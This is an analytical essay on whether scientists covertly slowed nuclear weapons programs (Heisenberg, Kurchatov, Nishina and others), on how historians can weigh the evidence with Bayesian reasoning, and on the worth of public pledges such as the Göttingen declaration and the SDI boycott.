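A program that pursues both plutonium and enriched uranium can build its first bomb as soon as either is ready, so holding up one route can delay the bomb only until the other is ready. The Soviet Union tested a plutonium bomb in August 1949 and obtained no highly enriched uranium until 1951. Holding up enrichment for another year would not have delayed the first bomb, and holding up plutonium could have delayed it by only about two years, until the uranium arrived. Beria could probably have shortened that delay by moving people and money to the enrichment plants. A longer delay would have required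 people on both routes to hold back.

### How many people can keep the secret

Recruiting more people increases the risk of exposure. If each member independently has a 90 percent chance of keeping the secret, the chance that all of them keep it is 0.9 raised to the power of the number of members.

| People who know | Chance that all keep the secret |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.005 |

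For a group of fifty to have an even chance of staying hidden, each member would need a 98.6 percent chance of keeping the secret. The odds also get worse over time. If the 90 percent chance of keeping the secret covers only one year, ten people have the same poor chance of staying hidden for five years as fifty people have for one.

A small group is more likely to stay hidden, but it will seldom control enough of a large program to delay it. A group large enough to have members on every route and every checking team will probably include someone who talks. The few saboteurs in Block 50 avoided this problem because their laboratory made the whole product.

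The calculation assumes that members act independently, which real conspirators seldom do. They choose people they trust, and friends may keep quiet out of loyalty to each other. In the extreme case, either everyone keeps the secret or everyone talks, and the chance of success is 90 percent regardless of group size. The estimate for fifty people ranges from 0.5 percent to 90 percent, depending on how independently members act, which nobody could check in advance.

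A connected group may be easier to arrest. Harry Gold carried information from Klaus Fuchs and another Los Alamos spy, David Greenglass, to Soviet officers. According to Wellerstein, Gold told the FBI everything when he was caught, partly because he wanted the agents to like him. Theodore Hall had used a different courier, so Gold could not incriminate him. People who want to slow a program could likewise protect themselves by working in separate groups that do not know about each other. But the groups could not then agree on which tasks to delay, and one group's delay might not slow the program any further if another group was holding up a parallel task for longer.

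If many scientists dislike a project, they can slow it without conspiring. Each can do a little less without telling anyone, as some of the Yugoslav scientists may have done after 1974, so nobody has names to betray. If everyone on a four-year project works at 80 percent of full speed, the project takes five years. Spare time in the schedule for some tasks does not prevent the delay, because every task is late. The scientists who left Yugoslavia for better careers did not need a secret agreement either.

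Scientists can slow a program together without an explicit agreement only if many of them already dislike the work, because organizing the slowdown would turn it into a conspiracy. A few enthusiasts can still defeat it if they hold the important positions. In the Soviet project, most physicists believed the country needed the bomb, so someone like Landau could not count on others to slow down with him.

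Widespread silence may also show outsiders that a group has something to hide. When American and British physicists stopped publishing on fission to avoid helping Germany, the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that American journals had not responded to one of his articles. He concluded that the Americans must be working on a bomb. Ethan Pollock tells the story in *Contingencies of the early nuclear arms race* (Schweber, Wellerstein and colleagues, 2011).

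### One adviser at the start

One person can have a large effect if he advises the government before it commits to a program, when there are no second teams and he needs no accomplices. Those who credit Heisenberg with stopping the German bomb place him in this position, though Army Ordnance had other advisers.

Kurchatov came closer to being able to slow a whole program. In late 1942 Soviet officials showed him the MAUD Committee's report, which their intelligence service had obtained more than a year after the British began the work. Officials had done nothing with it at first, partly because the German army was approaching Moscow. Beria also suspected that the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union spend heavily on work with no future, according to Carnegie Corporation (1995).

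Kurchatov had good reasons to confirm the suspicion that the report was dubious, and Beria would have been inclined to believe him. Kurchatov doubted that the Soviet Union could build a bomb during the war, wanted to do something useful for the front, and wasn't sure he was the right person for the job. Instead, he wrote that the report was clearly the work of very good physicists and that a bomb was much more feasible than he and his colleagues had thought.

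A dishonest answer might have delayed the project, but probably not for long. Stalin had already signed the directive that started it. He had also consulted several scientists without telling them about the intelligence, according to The New York Review of Books' review of Holloway's book. If they had all called a bomb impossible, their answers would have conflicted with a British report they didn't know he had. A government's official advisers also cannot easily stop an enthusiastic outsider from reopening the question. Flerov, who was convinced that the Americans were at work on a bomb, had written to a scientist who advised the State Defense Committee, and when nothing happened, he wrote to Stalin.

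If scientists had falsely advised Stalin in 1942 that an atomic bomb was impossible, Hiroshima would have disproved them in August 1945. The Soviet project was small until then, so the advice could at most have deprived it of nearly three years of laboratory results, which were useful but far from a bomb. Early false advice has the greatest effect when no other country is about to disprove it.

### Rival teams and stolen results

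The Soviet Union could compare its scientists' work with the results of a foreign program. Fuchs sent information from Los Alamos about plutonium and the design of the implosion bomb, and later about work on the hydrogen bomb. Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of the intelligence. Kurchatov passed some of it to Khariton and hid its source from most others.

There is clearer evidence that the Soviet project used scientists to check Fuchs's information than that Beria used the information to check on his scientists. Schweber and Wellerstein write that the project set up separate, parallel efforts to find out whether the intelligence was reliable, because the Americans might have planted it, and that specialists from occupied Germany formed the core of these efforts. Holloway gives the Germans a smaller part. He cites a figure of about 200 people taken to the Soviet Union, some of whom did not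 work directly on the project, and mainly mentions their work on uranium enrichment.

Comparing Soviet measurements with American ones to test a spy's information could also expose a dishonest scientist. If the two differed sharply, Kurchatov would know that one was wrong. A scientist who wanted to report a false value could not have adjusted it to match an American figure he had never seen. Neither Holloway nor Schweber and Wellerstein describe anyone being caught this way, so this use of the information is possible but not established.

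The secrecy about Fuchs may have discouraged false results even without a comparison. According to Holloway, many of the scientists believed another group was working on the same problems, because Kurchatov, who became famous for his intuition, seemed to know answers that nobody around them had found. A scientist who thinks a second team exists has reason to expect it to catch his errors, even if the team is imaginary.

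All these checks depended on Kurchatov, because Beria could not interpret the results himself. A second source of information makes ordinary scientists less indispensable but gives more power to the person who compares the sources. Beria seems to have understood this. The Nuclear Museum describes him as particularly suspicious of Kurchatov and says that people in the project were under constant surveillance.

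The American design also reduced the state's dependence on its own designers. Khariton told Holloway that he and Kurchatov copied the plutonium bomb because they were under pressure to finish quickly. A designer could still work slowly or let a fault into a component, but he could hardly argue for abandoning implosion as unworkable when the Americans had already used it on Nagasaki.

The stolen information was a less reliable guide to the hydrogen bomb. In 1948 Fuchs passed on an account of the design that Edward Teller's group was studying. The Soviet government responded by setting up two groups. It gave Fuchs's information to Yakov Zeldovich's group and withheld it from Igor Tamm's, which included Sakharov. Tamm's group produced the layer cake design, which the Soviet Union tested first. After Truman's order, American physicists found the design Fuchs had described less and less promising.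 A Soviet physicist who had correctly said in 1948 that it would not work would have been contradicting what looked like the best American opinion, and an official who trusted the intelligence could have mistaken that good judgment for obstruction.

The United States created a second weapons laboratory in 1952 at Livermore, California, as a rival to Los Alamos. It opened too late to make much difference to the first hydrogen bomb test that November. After that, if scientists at Los Alamos tried to restrain the program by dismissing a promising design, they had to expect that Livermore might take it up and succeed. Two laboratories that compete for money also have a reason to point out each other's mistakes. But staff at both may share the same reluctance, and a rival that is too enthusiastic about a design can mislead a government as much as scientists who oppose it.

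### Projects that stall without restraint

Many weapons programs fail even though nobody is trying to hold them back. In *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, Hymans counts seventeen dedicated nuclear weapons projects, meaning those that followed a clear commitment to the bomb at the highest political level. All seven that began before 1970 succeeded, taking about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2013, taking about seventeen years on average.

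| Start | Succeeded | Failed | Unresolved in 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1970 | United States, Soviet Union, Britain, France, China, Israel, India | None | None |
| 1970 or later | South Africa, Pakistan, North Korea | Libya, South Korea, Yugoslavia, Brazil, Iraq, Syria | Iran |

The early programs have a perfect record partly because of how the list defines a program. It omits the wartime German project because Germany's leaders never committed to building a bomb. It also omits Yugoslavia's first program and counts the country only among the later projects. A program that ends early may look less dedicated than it was, and leaving out such programs raises the early success rate. But with both cases added, the early group would still have seven successes in nine attempts, compared with three in nine for the later projects with a known outcome. Hymans also says the general pattern remains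 if researchers classify some countries differently.

The later projects should have been easier, since most of the basic science was public. Hymans rejects two obvious explanations for the slowdown, the Non-Proliferation Treaty and lack of money. The treaty, which took effect in 1970, commits most countries to do without nuclear weapons and submit to inspections. But its inspections and export controls were weak until the early 1990s, and the slowdown was already visible by then. Lack of money doesn't explain the slowdown either, because the countries that succeeded were poorer on average when they started than the countries that failed.

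Hymans's own explanation is management. He argues that a project runs well when leaders give scientists and engineers enough resources, let them control their own work and win their commitment, usually through national pride. Governments with strong rules and professional civil services tend to do this. A strongman who rules through personal loyalty can easily interfere in technical decisions, and his officials may favor flatterers over competent people.

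Hymans uses China to show how management can overcome a bad political system. General Nie Rongzhen protected the scientists from Mao Zedong's interference, and China tested its first bomb nine years after starting, three years ahead of its target. Hymans argues that if the test had come three years later, on schedule, the project would have run into the Cultural Revolution, as China's nuclear submarine project did, when many of the country's experts were sent to work on farms.

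Scientists who want to build a weapon can still fail, as Iraq's did. After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered the country's nuclear scientists to build a weapon, and they responded enthusiastically. Iraq spent about a billion dollars over nearly a decade, but by the Gulf War of 1991 it had produced only tiny amounts of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. After invading Kuwait, the Iraqis rushed to make one bomb from fuel that France and Russia had supplied years earlier, but made almost no progress.

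Hymans blames the leadership for the failure in Iraq. He says years of distrustful and domineering treatment wore down the scientists' morale, and that the program came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. Kampani disagrees about the cause, pointing out that Saddam left the scientists largely alone from 1981 to 1987 and that they achieved little. The harsh interference began only when Saddam's son-in-law, Hussein Kamel, took over in 1987.

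Kampani puts more blame on Jafar Dhia Jafar, the scientist who led the enrichment work. Jafar insisted on building the process around a Penning ionization gauge instead of using the calutron, the electromagnetic separator that had already worked in the Manhattan Project. He also kept groups of scientists from talking to each other. Kampani treats both decisions as bad management, though someone who wanted to slow the program might well have done the same. Kampani adds that Iraq lacked skilled people and industry, and asks why the same government succeeded with missiles and with chemical and biological weapons.

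Hymans replies that Saddam always had power over his scientists and that Kamel made this much worse. This does not fully answer the point about timing. Kampani's account fits the early years better, though lack of industry and fear could both have harmed the program. Neither account requires the scientists to have wanted the program to fail.

Matthew Fuhrmann objects more broadly that Hymans dismisses other explanations too quickly. The Soviet Union under Stalin was a clear case of personal rule, yet its program was the second most efficient. The United States was the fastest, even though it scored lower than several other countries on the measure of government capacity Hymans used. Fuhrmann thinks leaders' determination matters too, since the Americans were fighting the largest war in history. Hymans answers that he compared only governments already committed to the bomb, though he accepts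 that their determination still varied. He adds that an eager leader can do as much harm as good, as Mao did. He also says institutions only make good or bad management more likely, so a capable manager or an unusual situation can change the result.

These objections weaken the claim that management is the main cause, but they do not make restraint a better explanation. Fuhrmann and Kampani both accept that the slowdown is real and that poor management contributed to it. If a program would have failed anyway, a scientist who held back did not change whether the state got its weapon, though he might have affected how long it kept trying or how much it spent.

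Scientists may therefore seldom have both the chance to hold back and the chance to make a difference by doing so. In a secretive program with poor checks, like Iraq's, a scientist could have hidden bad work fairly easily, but there was little progress to delay. A delay would matter more in a program with rival teams and expert review, but other people there are better able to notice bad work or do the work themselves. However, Hymans argues that successful programs also give scientists more control over their work, and so more room to hold back. He expects them to use that freedom to finish the weapon, because they usually share the government's goal.

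## How restraint could be proved afterward

Even a scientist who successfully held a program back would be hard to identify later. Restraint can lead to a slow program or a wrong calculation, but so can incompetence, low priority or a lack of resources. When these explanations predict the same visible record, nobody can tell from that record alone which is correct.

American scientists faced this problem during the war. In 1944 a German journal published a paper on uranium-238 that two of Heisenberg's co-workers had first written as a secret report in January 1942. Its open publication suggested that the Germans were a long way from a bomb. In a letter of 4 March 1944, quoted in *How Realistic Was the Threat of “Hitler’s Atomic Bomb”?* (Popp, de Klerk and Reed, 2026), Oppenheimer warned a security officer that the paper might reflect "a deliberate or a feigned or an enforced ignorance". In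 1954 the Gray board had much the same difficulty in judging Oppenheimer.

### One slow program, four explanations

Historians can make progress by looking for something that the explanations predict differently.

| Explanation | What it predicts besides a slow program |
|---|---|
| Restraint | Scientists know more in private than they tell officials |
| Incompetence | Private notes contain the same mistakes as official reports |
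| Low priority | Budgets are small and scientists have time for other research |
| Lack of resources | Scientists ask for materials and do not get them |

The German record fits well with the nuclear program having been a low priority. Popp and colleagues give an estimate of 10 million marks for the whole wartime nuclear budget, against 2 billion for the V-2 rocket. They also point to about 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays published in German journals during the war, by Heisenberg, Bothe and Harteck among others. Physicists racing to build a weapon would hardly have had time to write so many. But a physicist who was withholding effort might also have retreated into cosmic rays, so the papers show that the physicists had spare time but not why they had it.

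The same secret reports have led scholars to opposite conclusions about how hard the Germans worked. Walker thinks they did try, in one sense, because they did as much as they could with the materials they had. Popp and colleagues disagree sharply. They point to the army's review of February 1942, which praises plutonium as an explosive in its introduction and conclusion. But its technical part, which draws on 140 secret reports, describes no work on plutonium. It also leaves out the fission of uranium-235 by fast neutrons, which is how a bomb works.

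If Popp and colleagues are right, the physicists could have done more, which is one of the conditions for covert restraint. The three authors ask whether the physicists were keeping their distance from a brutal regime, and answer, "We will never know." They also offer a more ordinary explanation, that Heisenberg had been assigned to design a source of heat and nobody had told him to design a bomb.

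### Claims made after the event

A scientist can later say what he was thinking, which no document records, but he may have had good reason to say it even if it was false.

After 1945, German physicists faced two charges, that they had served Hitler and that they had failed at physics. Goudsmit made the charge of failure in a 1947 book. According to Physics Today, he wrote it because statements by German scientists had infuriated him, and he argued that Heisenberg's group had misunderstood the bomb and then made up the story of a peaceful reactor to explain its failure. Physicists could answer both charges by claiming restraint. Walker traces the controversy more to the period just after the war than to the war itself, as one would expect if many of the claims were replies to accusations.

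A scientist whose government is still in power has the opposite incentive. He has every reason to deny having held back and no reason to claim it falsely, so an admission from him is stronger evidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 90 percent of physicists who had restrained a defeated regime's program would say so afterward, and that 50 percent of those who had not would make the same claim. The claim is then only 1.8 times as likely from someone who held back as from someone who did not. If the regime survives and punishes saboteurs, perhaps 2 percent of those who had held back would admit it, and 0.1 percent of the others would falsely confess. An admission is then 20 times as likely from someone who held back. A denial is almost no evidence either way, because 98 percent of those who held back and 99.9 percent of the others would issue one.

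Oppenheimer's denials in 1954 did little to help him, and his defense had to rely on the committee's papers and other people's testimony. Bethe's admission that he had hoped the hydrogen bomb would prove impossible deserves more weight because it went against his own interest.

A claim is also more useful if it is specific enough to check. Historians could check and refute Heisenberg's claim about plutonium, but his vaguer hints of restraint have lasted much longer.

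### Words and deeds from the time

Secretly recorded talk, such as that in the Farm Hall transcripts and the KGB's file on Landau, is better evidence of what people believed than of why they acted. The speakers were not addressing historians, but they may have been trying to impress their friends. Heisenberg had no time to prepare his disbelief at the news of Hiroshima, but within hours he and his colleagues were explaining why Germany had not built a bomb.

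Hahn said at Farm Hall that he would have sabotaged the war if he had been in a position to, which is a wish, not an account of anything he did. Physics Today describes the conversations there as those of men working through a shock, and warns against treating any one remark as a settled view. When Britain released the transcripts almost half a century later, two of the men who had been there still read them the way they wanted to. Weizsäcker said that they confirmed everything the group had said in public, and Bagge used them to claim that German physicists had never discussed building a bomb. Because the British mostly preserved the technical passages, a lack of remarks about conscience would also be weak evidence that nobody made any.

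A warning sent at personal risk is better evidence of intention, especially if the sender does not yet know how things will turn out. Houtermans took such a risk in 1941 when he sent his message about Heisenberg with Reiche. He therefore probably believed the message, but the risk does not show that he was well informed. Popp and colleagues note that in August of that year he also outlined a reactor for producing plutonium. He may have wanted to look useful, or he may have found the problem too interesting to ignore. Someone who knew only about the outline would have taken him for an eager weapons scientist.

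Actions can also be evidence of intention if they are hard to explain otherwise. The most interesting example in the German case involves two captured cyclotrons, one in Copenhagen and one in Paris. Popp and colleagues believe these were Germany's only realistic means of making enough plutonium to study. They report that Heisenberg blocked plans to bring the Copenhagen cyclotron to Germany, with help from Weizsäcker, whose father held a high post in the Foreign Office. In Paris, the physicist Wolfgang Gentner kept members of the uranium project from using the other cyclotron.

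Heisenberg's effort to protect the Copenhagen cyclotron does not by itself prove restraint, though it looks more like restraint than anything he told officials. The cyclotron belonged to Niels Bohr's institute, and Landsman says Heisenberg tried to stop the occupiers from plundering several laboratories, including those of the University of Leiden. A wish to protect colleagues explains all of these efforts, while a wish to prevent a bomb explains only the one in Copenhagen. Crediting him with restraint would require evidence that he treated the cyclotron differently from other equipment, or that he told someone at the time what it could be used for.

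Accounts from colleagues help most when the colleagues could not have agreed on a story, as with Balachowsky's diary entry about Fleck's broken flask, or when they had reason to say the opposite, as with Teller's statement that he did not mean to call Oppenheimer disloyal.

### What papers and uranium can show

Technical papers can establish what a scientist knew and when. They can also reveal false results, because later physicists can repeat a measurement or calculate what it should have been. The papers seldom contain anything about motive.

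Historians long treated Bothe's graphite measurement as a damaging mistake. In *Nuclear archaeology reassesses Heisenberg’s last reactor experiment*, Park, Robertson and colleagues (2026) estimate that his graphite contained impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 in the graphite the Americans used. German manufacturers made graphite from coal-based coke, which contains more boron than the petroleum coke that a British blockade had cut off in January 1940. They calculate that no reactor could have worked with German uranium and either Bothe's graphite or a purer batch from late in the war. Bothe was therefore right that this graphite was unsuitable, and anyone who suspected him of sabotage would have been blaming him for a delay he did not cause.

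Uranium surviving from the project provides another check. *Uranium from German Nuclear Power Projects of the 1940s* (Mayer, Wallenius and colleagues, 2015) examined two of the five-centimeter cubes from the later reactor experiments and a plate from an earlier design. Purified uranium contains almost no thorium at first, but its uranium-234 slowly decays into thorium-230, so the ratio between the two shows when the uranium was last purified. The plate dated from about August 1940, and the best measurement for the cubes pointed to late 1943. The study found no enrichment in any of the samples.

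The team also looked for plutonium, a sign that the uranium had been in a working reactor. It found about 1.5 parts of plutonium in 100 trillion parts of uranium, no more than natural ore contains. *Forensic investigation of uranium from German nuclear projects from the 1940s* (Wallenius, 2015) presented this to the public as proof that the Germans had never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction.

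The scientific paper supports a narrower conclusion. Fermi's first reactor ran for four and a half minutes at half a watt. The team calculated that a run like that would have increased the plutonium in the samples by only about a twentieth, too little to notice. The result therefore rules out a long run at any substantial power, at least with these pieces of uranium, but not a brief success. It also can't establish motive, because uranium from a sabotaged reactor would look the same as uranium from one that failed for lack of heavy water.

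Park and colleagues learned more from a computer model of the last German reactor, which Heisenberg's team assembled in the spring of 1945 from 664 uranium cubes hanging in heavy water. They calculate that each generation of neutrons was 94 percent as large as the one before. A self-sustaining reaction needs 100 percent. The gap was hard to close because about 16 percent of the neutrons were leaking out, and the only good remedy was a much larger core, with about twice the uranium and more than twice the heavy water. Even with every cube and every liter in Germany, the team would have reached only 96 percent.

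In 1947 Heisenberg told readers of *Nature* that "a relatively small amount of uranium" would probably have been enough. He was wrong, though he had to estimate by hand what Park's team could calculate for 1,222 arrangements. His measurements agree better with the team's model. He and Wirtz reported that the loaded reactor increased the number of neutrons in the surrounding graphite and water by a factor of 6.7, and the model gives 6.5. This is a loose check because the original figure could easily have been off by a quarter. The German results and the model agree more closely on how the same mixture would have behaved in an infinitely large reactor. A team faking its results to make the reactor look hopeless would probably not have produced numbers this close to the model's.

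The shortage of materials is enough to explain why the reactor failed in 1945, but the shortage itself needs explaining. Popp and colleagues write that Harteck's improved process raised heavy water output from 10 to 180 kilograms a month, and that Germany could have built several more plants at home using this process. Someone who wanted to prevent a reactor could have argued against those plants years earlier, and the state of the uranium in 1945 would not reveal this. The documents might not reveal it either, because the risk of bombing was an honest argument against the plants.

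Covert restraint requires both intention and effect, so a strong case needs evidence of both, and the best evidence for each is different. The strongest evidence of intention is a risky message from an informed person, especially if the scientist's conduct matches it. Secretly recorded conversations and independent accounts from colleagues come next. A later claim is the weakest, unless it harmed the person who made it. Technical papers and physical remains are much better evidence of effect than anything the scientist said about himself.

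### An example with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is a way to combine such evidence. One starts with the odds that a claim is true, then multiplies them by how many times more likely each new piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose that, before seeing any evidence, we think there is a 10 percent chance that a physicist restrained his program, or odds of 1 to 9. After the war he says that he did, which he is 1.8 times as likely to say if it is true as if it is false. The odds become 1.8 to 9, or 17 percent. Then a warning turns up that a friend sent abroad during the war. This is five times as likely if the physicist restrained the program, so the odds rise to 9 to 9, or 50 percent. Finally, a secret recording shows that he was astonished when the enemy succeeded. Someone who had held back a feasible weapon would not be so surprised, so his reaction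 is only one fifth as likely under restraint, and the chance falls back to 17 percent.

All of these numbers are invented. The table repeats the calculation from two other starting points.

| Evidence | Odds multiplied by | Skeptic | Middle | Sympathizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 2% | 10% | 30% |
| Later claim | 1.8 | 4% | 17% | 44% |
| Early warning | 5 | 16% | 50% | 79% |
| Private surprise | 0.2 | 4% | 17% | 44% |

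A skeptic and a sympathizer can agree about every piece of evidence and still reach very different conclusions, because they began with different views of how likely covert restraint is. This may partly explain why the release of the Farm Hall transcripts settled so little. Nobody can look up how often scientists have restrained a program, because successful restraint stays hidden and isn't counted.

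The program's failure may not be evidence of restraint, though most of these arguments begin with it. If Germany was too short of materials to build a bomb, it would have failed whether or not Heisenberg held back, so the failure doesn't change the odds that he did.

A lack of written evidence is only weak evidence against restraint, because a careful person does not write down that he is sabotaging a weapon. Suppose that one in five scientists who held back left some trace from the time, and that nobody else left anything that looks like one. If historians search thoroughly and find nothing, the odds that a scientist held back fall by a fifth, which lowers a 10 percent chance to about 8 percent. A scientist who did hold back may also be unable to prove it, because he kept no record.

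### When two pieces of evidence are really one

The multiplication is valid only if each piece of evidence adds something the others do not. Suppose five colleagues repeat the physicist's later claim. If all six statements were independent, each would multiply the odds by 1.8, and the chance of restraint would rise from 10 percent to 79 percent. If the six had agreed on a story beforehand, the colleagues' statements would add nothing, and the chance would stay at the 17 percent given by the physicist's claim alone. If the colleagues knew a little of their own, and each of their statements multiplied the odds by 1.1, the chance would be 24 percent.

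The scientists at Farm Hall agreed on a common account of the project, so their later statements about it are hard to treat as independent. Jungk's book adds little because it relied on Heisenberg and Weizsäcker, two of those scientists.

The early warning in the example may also depend on the later claim. If the friend knew about the restraint only because the physicist had told him, both pieces of evidence come from the physicist's own statements about himself. One might then count only the warning. With the private surprise included, the chance of restraint ends at exactly 10 percent, where it began.

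Modern studies can also agree without being independent. Two papers from 2026, one by Popp and colleagues and one by Park's team, agree that Bothe's graphite was unsuitable. But Popp and colleagues cite earlier work by members of Park's team on this point, so their agreement is not separate confirmation.

### Japan as a test

Japan also lost the war without building an atomic bomb. *Wartime Nuclear Weapons Research in Germany and Japan* (Grunden, Walker and Yamazaki, 2005) explains how far each country got by the scientists' performance and motives and the support they received. Japan's army and navy worked separately, and the Hiroshima Peace Memorial Museum's *Let's Look at the Special Exhibit* describes the result as no concrete achievements. It is unclear how well a claim of restraint by one of the Japanese physicists would hold up.

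A scientist's choice of method might be evidence of restraint. Yoshio Nishina, who headed the work in Tokyo, tried to enrich uranium by thermal diffusion, which uses a difference in temperature to separate light atoms from heavy ones. Harteck's group in Germany had tried a version of this with uranium gas but gave up in the autumn of 1941 because it separated the uranium so poorly. The Americans used thermal diffusion only for a slight first enrichment, from 0.7 to 0.86 percent. The method would have suited a physicist who wanted to waste the army's time, but an honest physicist who did not know the German results might also have chosen it. In Kyoto, Bunsaku Arakatsu chose centrifuges, which proved better in the long run but needed many years of development. According to the Nuclear Museum, his work seems to have sped up in the last months of the war, which does not suggest that he was holding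 back.

Advice to officials is no easier to interpret. Nishina sat on a navy committee that met from July 1942 to March 1943. According to the Nuclear Museum, the committee concluded that the United States was probably working on a bomb but that neither the Americans nor the Germans could finish one during the war. This discouraging advice was wrong about the Americans, but German experts made a similar misjudgment, which makes an honest mistake more believable.

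Pessimism was also expressed in public. *Documenting Hiroshima of 1945*, from the Hiroshima Peace Media Center, recounts that in February 1945, when Japanese newspapers were presenting science as the way to win, a Hiroshima physicist named Mimura told the local paper that hopes for an atomic bomb were "simply wishful thinking". He had nothing to gain from saying this. If physicists with no program to restrain were so doubtful, Nishina's doubtful advice is weak evidence that he was trying to stop one.

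One document counts against restraint. An army or navy officer who interviewed Nishina during the war wrote a 23-page paper with details and diagrams of a weak atomic bomb. According to *Atomic Plans Return to Japan* (Physics Today, 2002), the paper was ordered destroyed when the war ended, but someone secretly gave it to Kazuo Kuroda, a research assistant on the project. Kuroda took a post in the United States, and the paper returned to Nishina's old institute only after Kuroda's death. It was not written to protect anyone's reputation, and it suggests that Nishina was willing to explain a bomb to the military, much as Heisenberg was willing to explain plutonium. The design could in theory have been weak on purpose, but it could also have been the best that Nishina or the officer could do.

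Japanese physicists also had a practical reason to play down their weapons work after the war. In October 1945 Nishina asked the occupying forces to let him go on using his cyclotrons for biology and medicine. They agreed, but the Nuclear Museum says that the American secretary of war then ordered every cyclotron in Japan destroyed. A scientist hoping to save his laboratory would naturally have described his wartime research as harmless. A claim of restraint made in those months would therefore deserve little weight, and the wartime record would not strengthen it.

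### The cases compared

By the same standards, only the prisoners at Buchenwald probably meet all the conditions for covert restraint, and even in their case the evidence comes mostly from their own accounts.

| Case | Intention to hold back | Concealment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landau | Good evidence that he wanted to do little; none that he wanted to weaken the bomb | Hidden from officials but not from friends | No known delay |
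| Heisenberg | Possible reluctance; no sign of a decision during the war | No plan known to hide; he told officials about plutonium | Probably none |
| Oppenheimer | Open opposition in 1949; no good evidence of obstruction later | None before Truman's decision; silence afterward | None, or a few months at most |
| Buchenwald prisoners | Probable, from several survivors' accounts | Successful for more than a year | Much useless vaccine, in an uncertain amount; little effect on the war |
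| Supek | Plausible, but mainly from his own later statements | He did theory openly and probably hid his reason | Perhaps a delayed reactor design that Tito might have shelved anyway |
| Yugoslav scientists after 1974 | Possible, from one participant's memory | Outward agreement | Unclear, since the program had few resources |
| Nishina and Arakatsu | No good evidence | None known | None known; the projects were far from a bomb |

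## What AI researchers' pledges are worth under state pressure

A pledge of restraint is a promise not to do certain work or help with it. Because other people know about the promise before they see what the scientist does, a pledge avoids the main weakness of a claim like Heisenberg's. But keeping it affects a weapon only if the state needed that scientist, and a government can make the promise hard to keep. In 2026 the US government did this to an AI company, while researchers at rival companies had to decide what their own promises required.

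### Four things people call pledges

| What people call a pledge | Who has to act on it | What would break it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise to refuse certain work | The signer | Doing the work | The Göttingen declaration of 1957 |
| Private intention to slow the work | One person, unknown to others | Nothing that others could see | What Powers believed of Heisenberg |
| Company policy | The managers | Acting against the rule before changing it | Google's AI Principles |
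| Call on the government | Officials | Nothing the signer does | The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of 2026 |

The number of signatures on a pledge means little without knowing what the signers promised. A private intention commits nobody, because the person can drop it without anyone knowing. A company policy binds the staff, but the managers who wrote it can change it. Someone who calls on the government to act can continue the same work without contradicting themselves.

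### The Göttingen declaration

In April 1957 eighteen West German nuclear scientists publicly opposed Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's plan to arm the country's forces with tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for use against troops. Some of them had already written privately to the authorities. According to the English text in the University of Göttingen's *The Manifesto*, none was willing to work on making, testing or using nuclear weapons, though they wanted to continue with peaceful nuclear energy.

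Heisenberg, Hahn, Laue, Wirtz and Weizsäcker, all of whom the British had held at Farm Hall, signed the 1957 Göttingen declaration. The University of Göttingen names Weizsäcker as its main author. Heisenberg's hints of 1946 had left historians arguing about what he had intended, but in 1957 he promised to do no weapons work. His reasons mattered much less this time, because a government that wanted the signatories' help would have met the same refusal whatever their motives. Lorenz, in a dissertation on the eighteen, describes them as united in action but diverse in their motives.

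However, Adenauer's plan did not depend on these men, because no German physicist had to build anything if an ally supplied the weapons. The Spectator's *Adenauer and the Gottingen Veto* (1957) treated the refusal as a hint about some future German bomb project, separate from the plans the scientists were denouncing. West Germany never built a bomb, so the promise never faced a serious test.

The declaration had more value as advice than as a pledge. The signers told the public that one tactical weapon could destroy a small town and that they knew of no way to protect a large population from hydrogen bombs. Scientists who advise on a weapon often hope to run the work on it, but the signers had just ruled that out.

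### The boycott of Star Wars money

In 1985, physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois began asking colleagues to boycott the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), President Ronald Reagan's "Star Wars" program to develop a space-based defense against nuclear missiles. The American Physical Society reproduces the pledge's wording, in which signers promised "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds" and to encourage others to refuse. The pledge was easy to check because a professor can hardly hide a research grant from his department.

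The boycott drew many more signers than the Göttingen declaration. By 13 May 1986, according to Physics Today, 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed, including the prominent physicists Steven Weinberg and Philip Anderson. Kogut, an organizer who thought SDI would make nuclear war more likely while offering only imaginary protection, later counted nearly 7,000 signers at more than 110 departments in *Say No to a 'Dumb, Dangerous' Program*. By early November, 545 of the 1,051 scientists in the departments reached by a British version had signed it, according to Physics Today's *Hundreds of British scientists pledge to boycott SDI research*.

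Even so, supporters and opponents of SDI agreed in May 1986 that the boycott was unlikely to cripple the program, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Scientists’ ‘Star Wars’ Protests Not Likely to Cripple Program*. The newspaper reported that 57 percent of the faculty in the top 20 physics departments had signed. The other 43 percent were free to apply, and the program needed only some of them. Its office for university research had drawn about 3,000 inquiries soon after it began recruiting in the spring of 1985. Physics Today's *APS groups discuss SDI impact on physics* reports that about 90 scientists, including John Wheeler and former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew, signed a statement in favor of the program. Many of the boycott's signers also gave up nothing, because a particle theorist like Weinberg would probably never have applied for missile defense money.

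The organizers also argued that researchers who took SDI money would lend their universities' names to the program just as it was seeking support in Congress. The boycott's second aim was to deny the program that endorsement, which it did, and this depended less on who could replace the boycotters. Critics told the Los Angeles Times they hoped Congress would now slow the funding, though it would be hard to say how much of any cut was due to the boycott.

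Jack Ruina shared the doubts about SDI but objected to the boycott. In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, he urged "extreme caution" in putting pressure on colleagues. There is also a practical reason for caution. Pressure can raise the number of signatures, but people who sign to please their colleagues may be the first to reconsider when someone offers them money.

Current and former scientists at industrial and government laboratories instead wrote to Congress in June 1986 to express their concerns about SDI, in *An Open Letter to the U.S. Congress* (1986). They wanted to correct the impression, which they blamed on the administration, that scientists almost unanimously supported the program. A scientist whose employer does weapons work risks more by refusing it than a professor does, and a letter to Congress is a safer way to object.

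### Google's promises from 2018 to 2025

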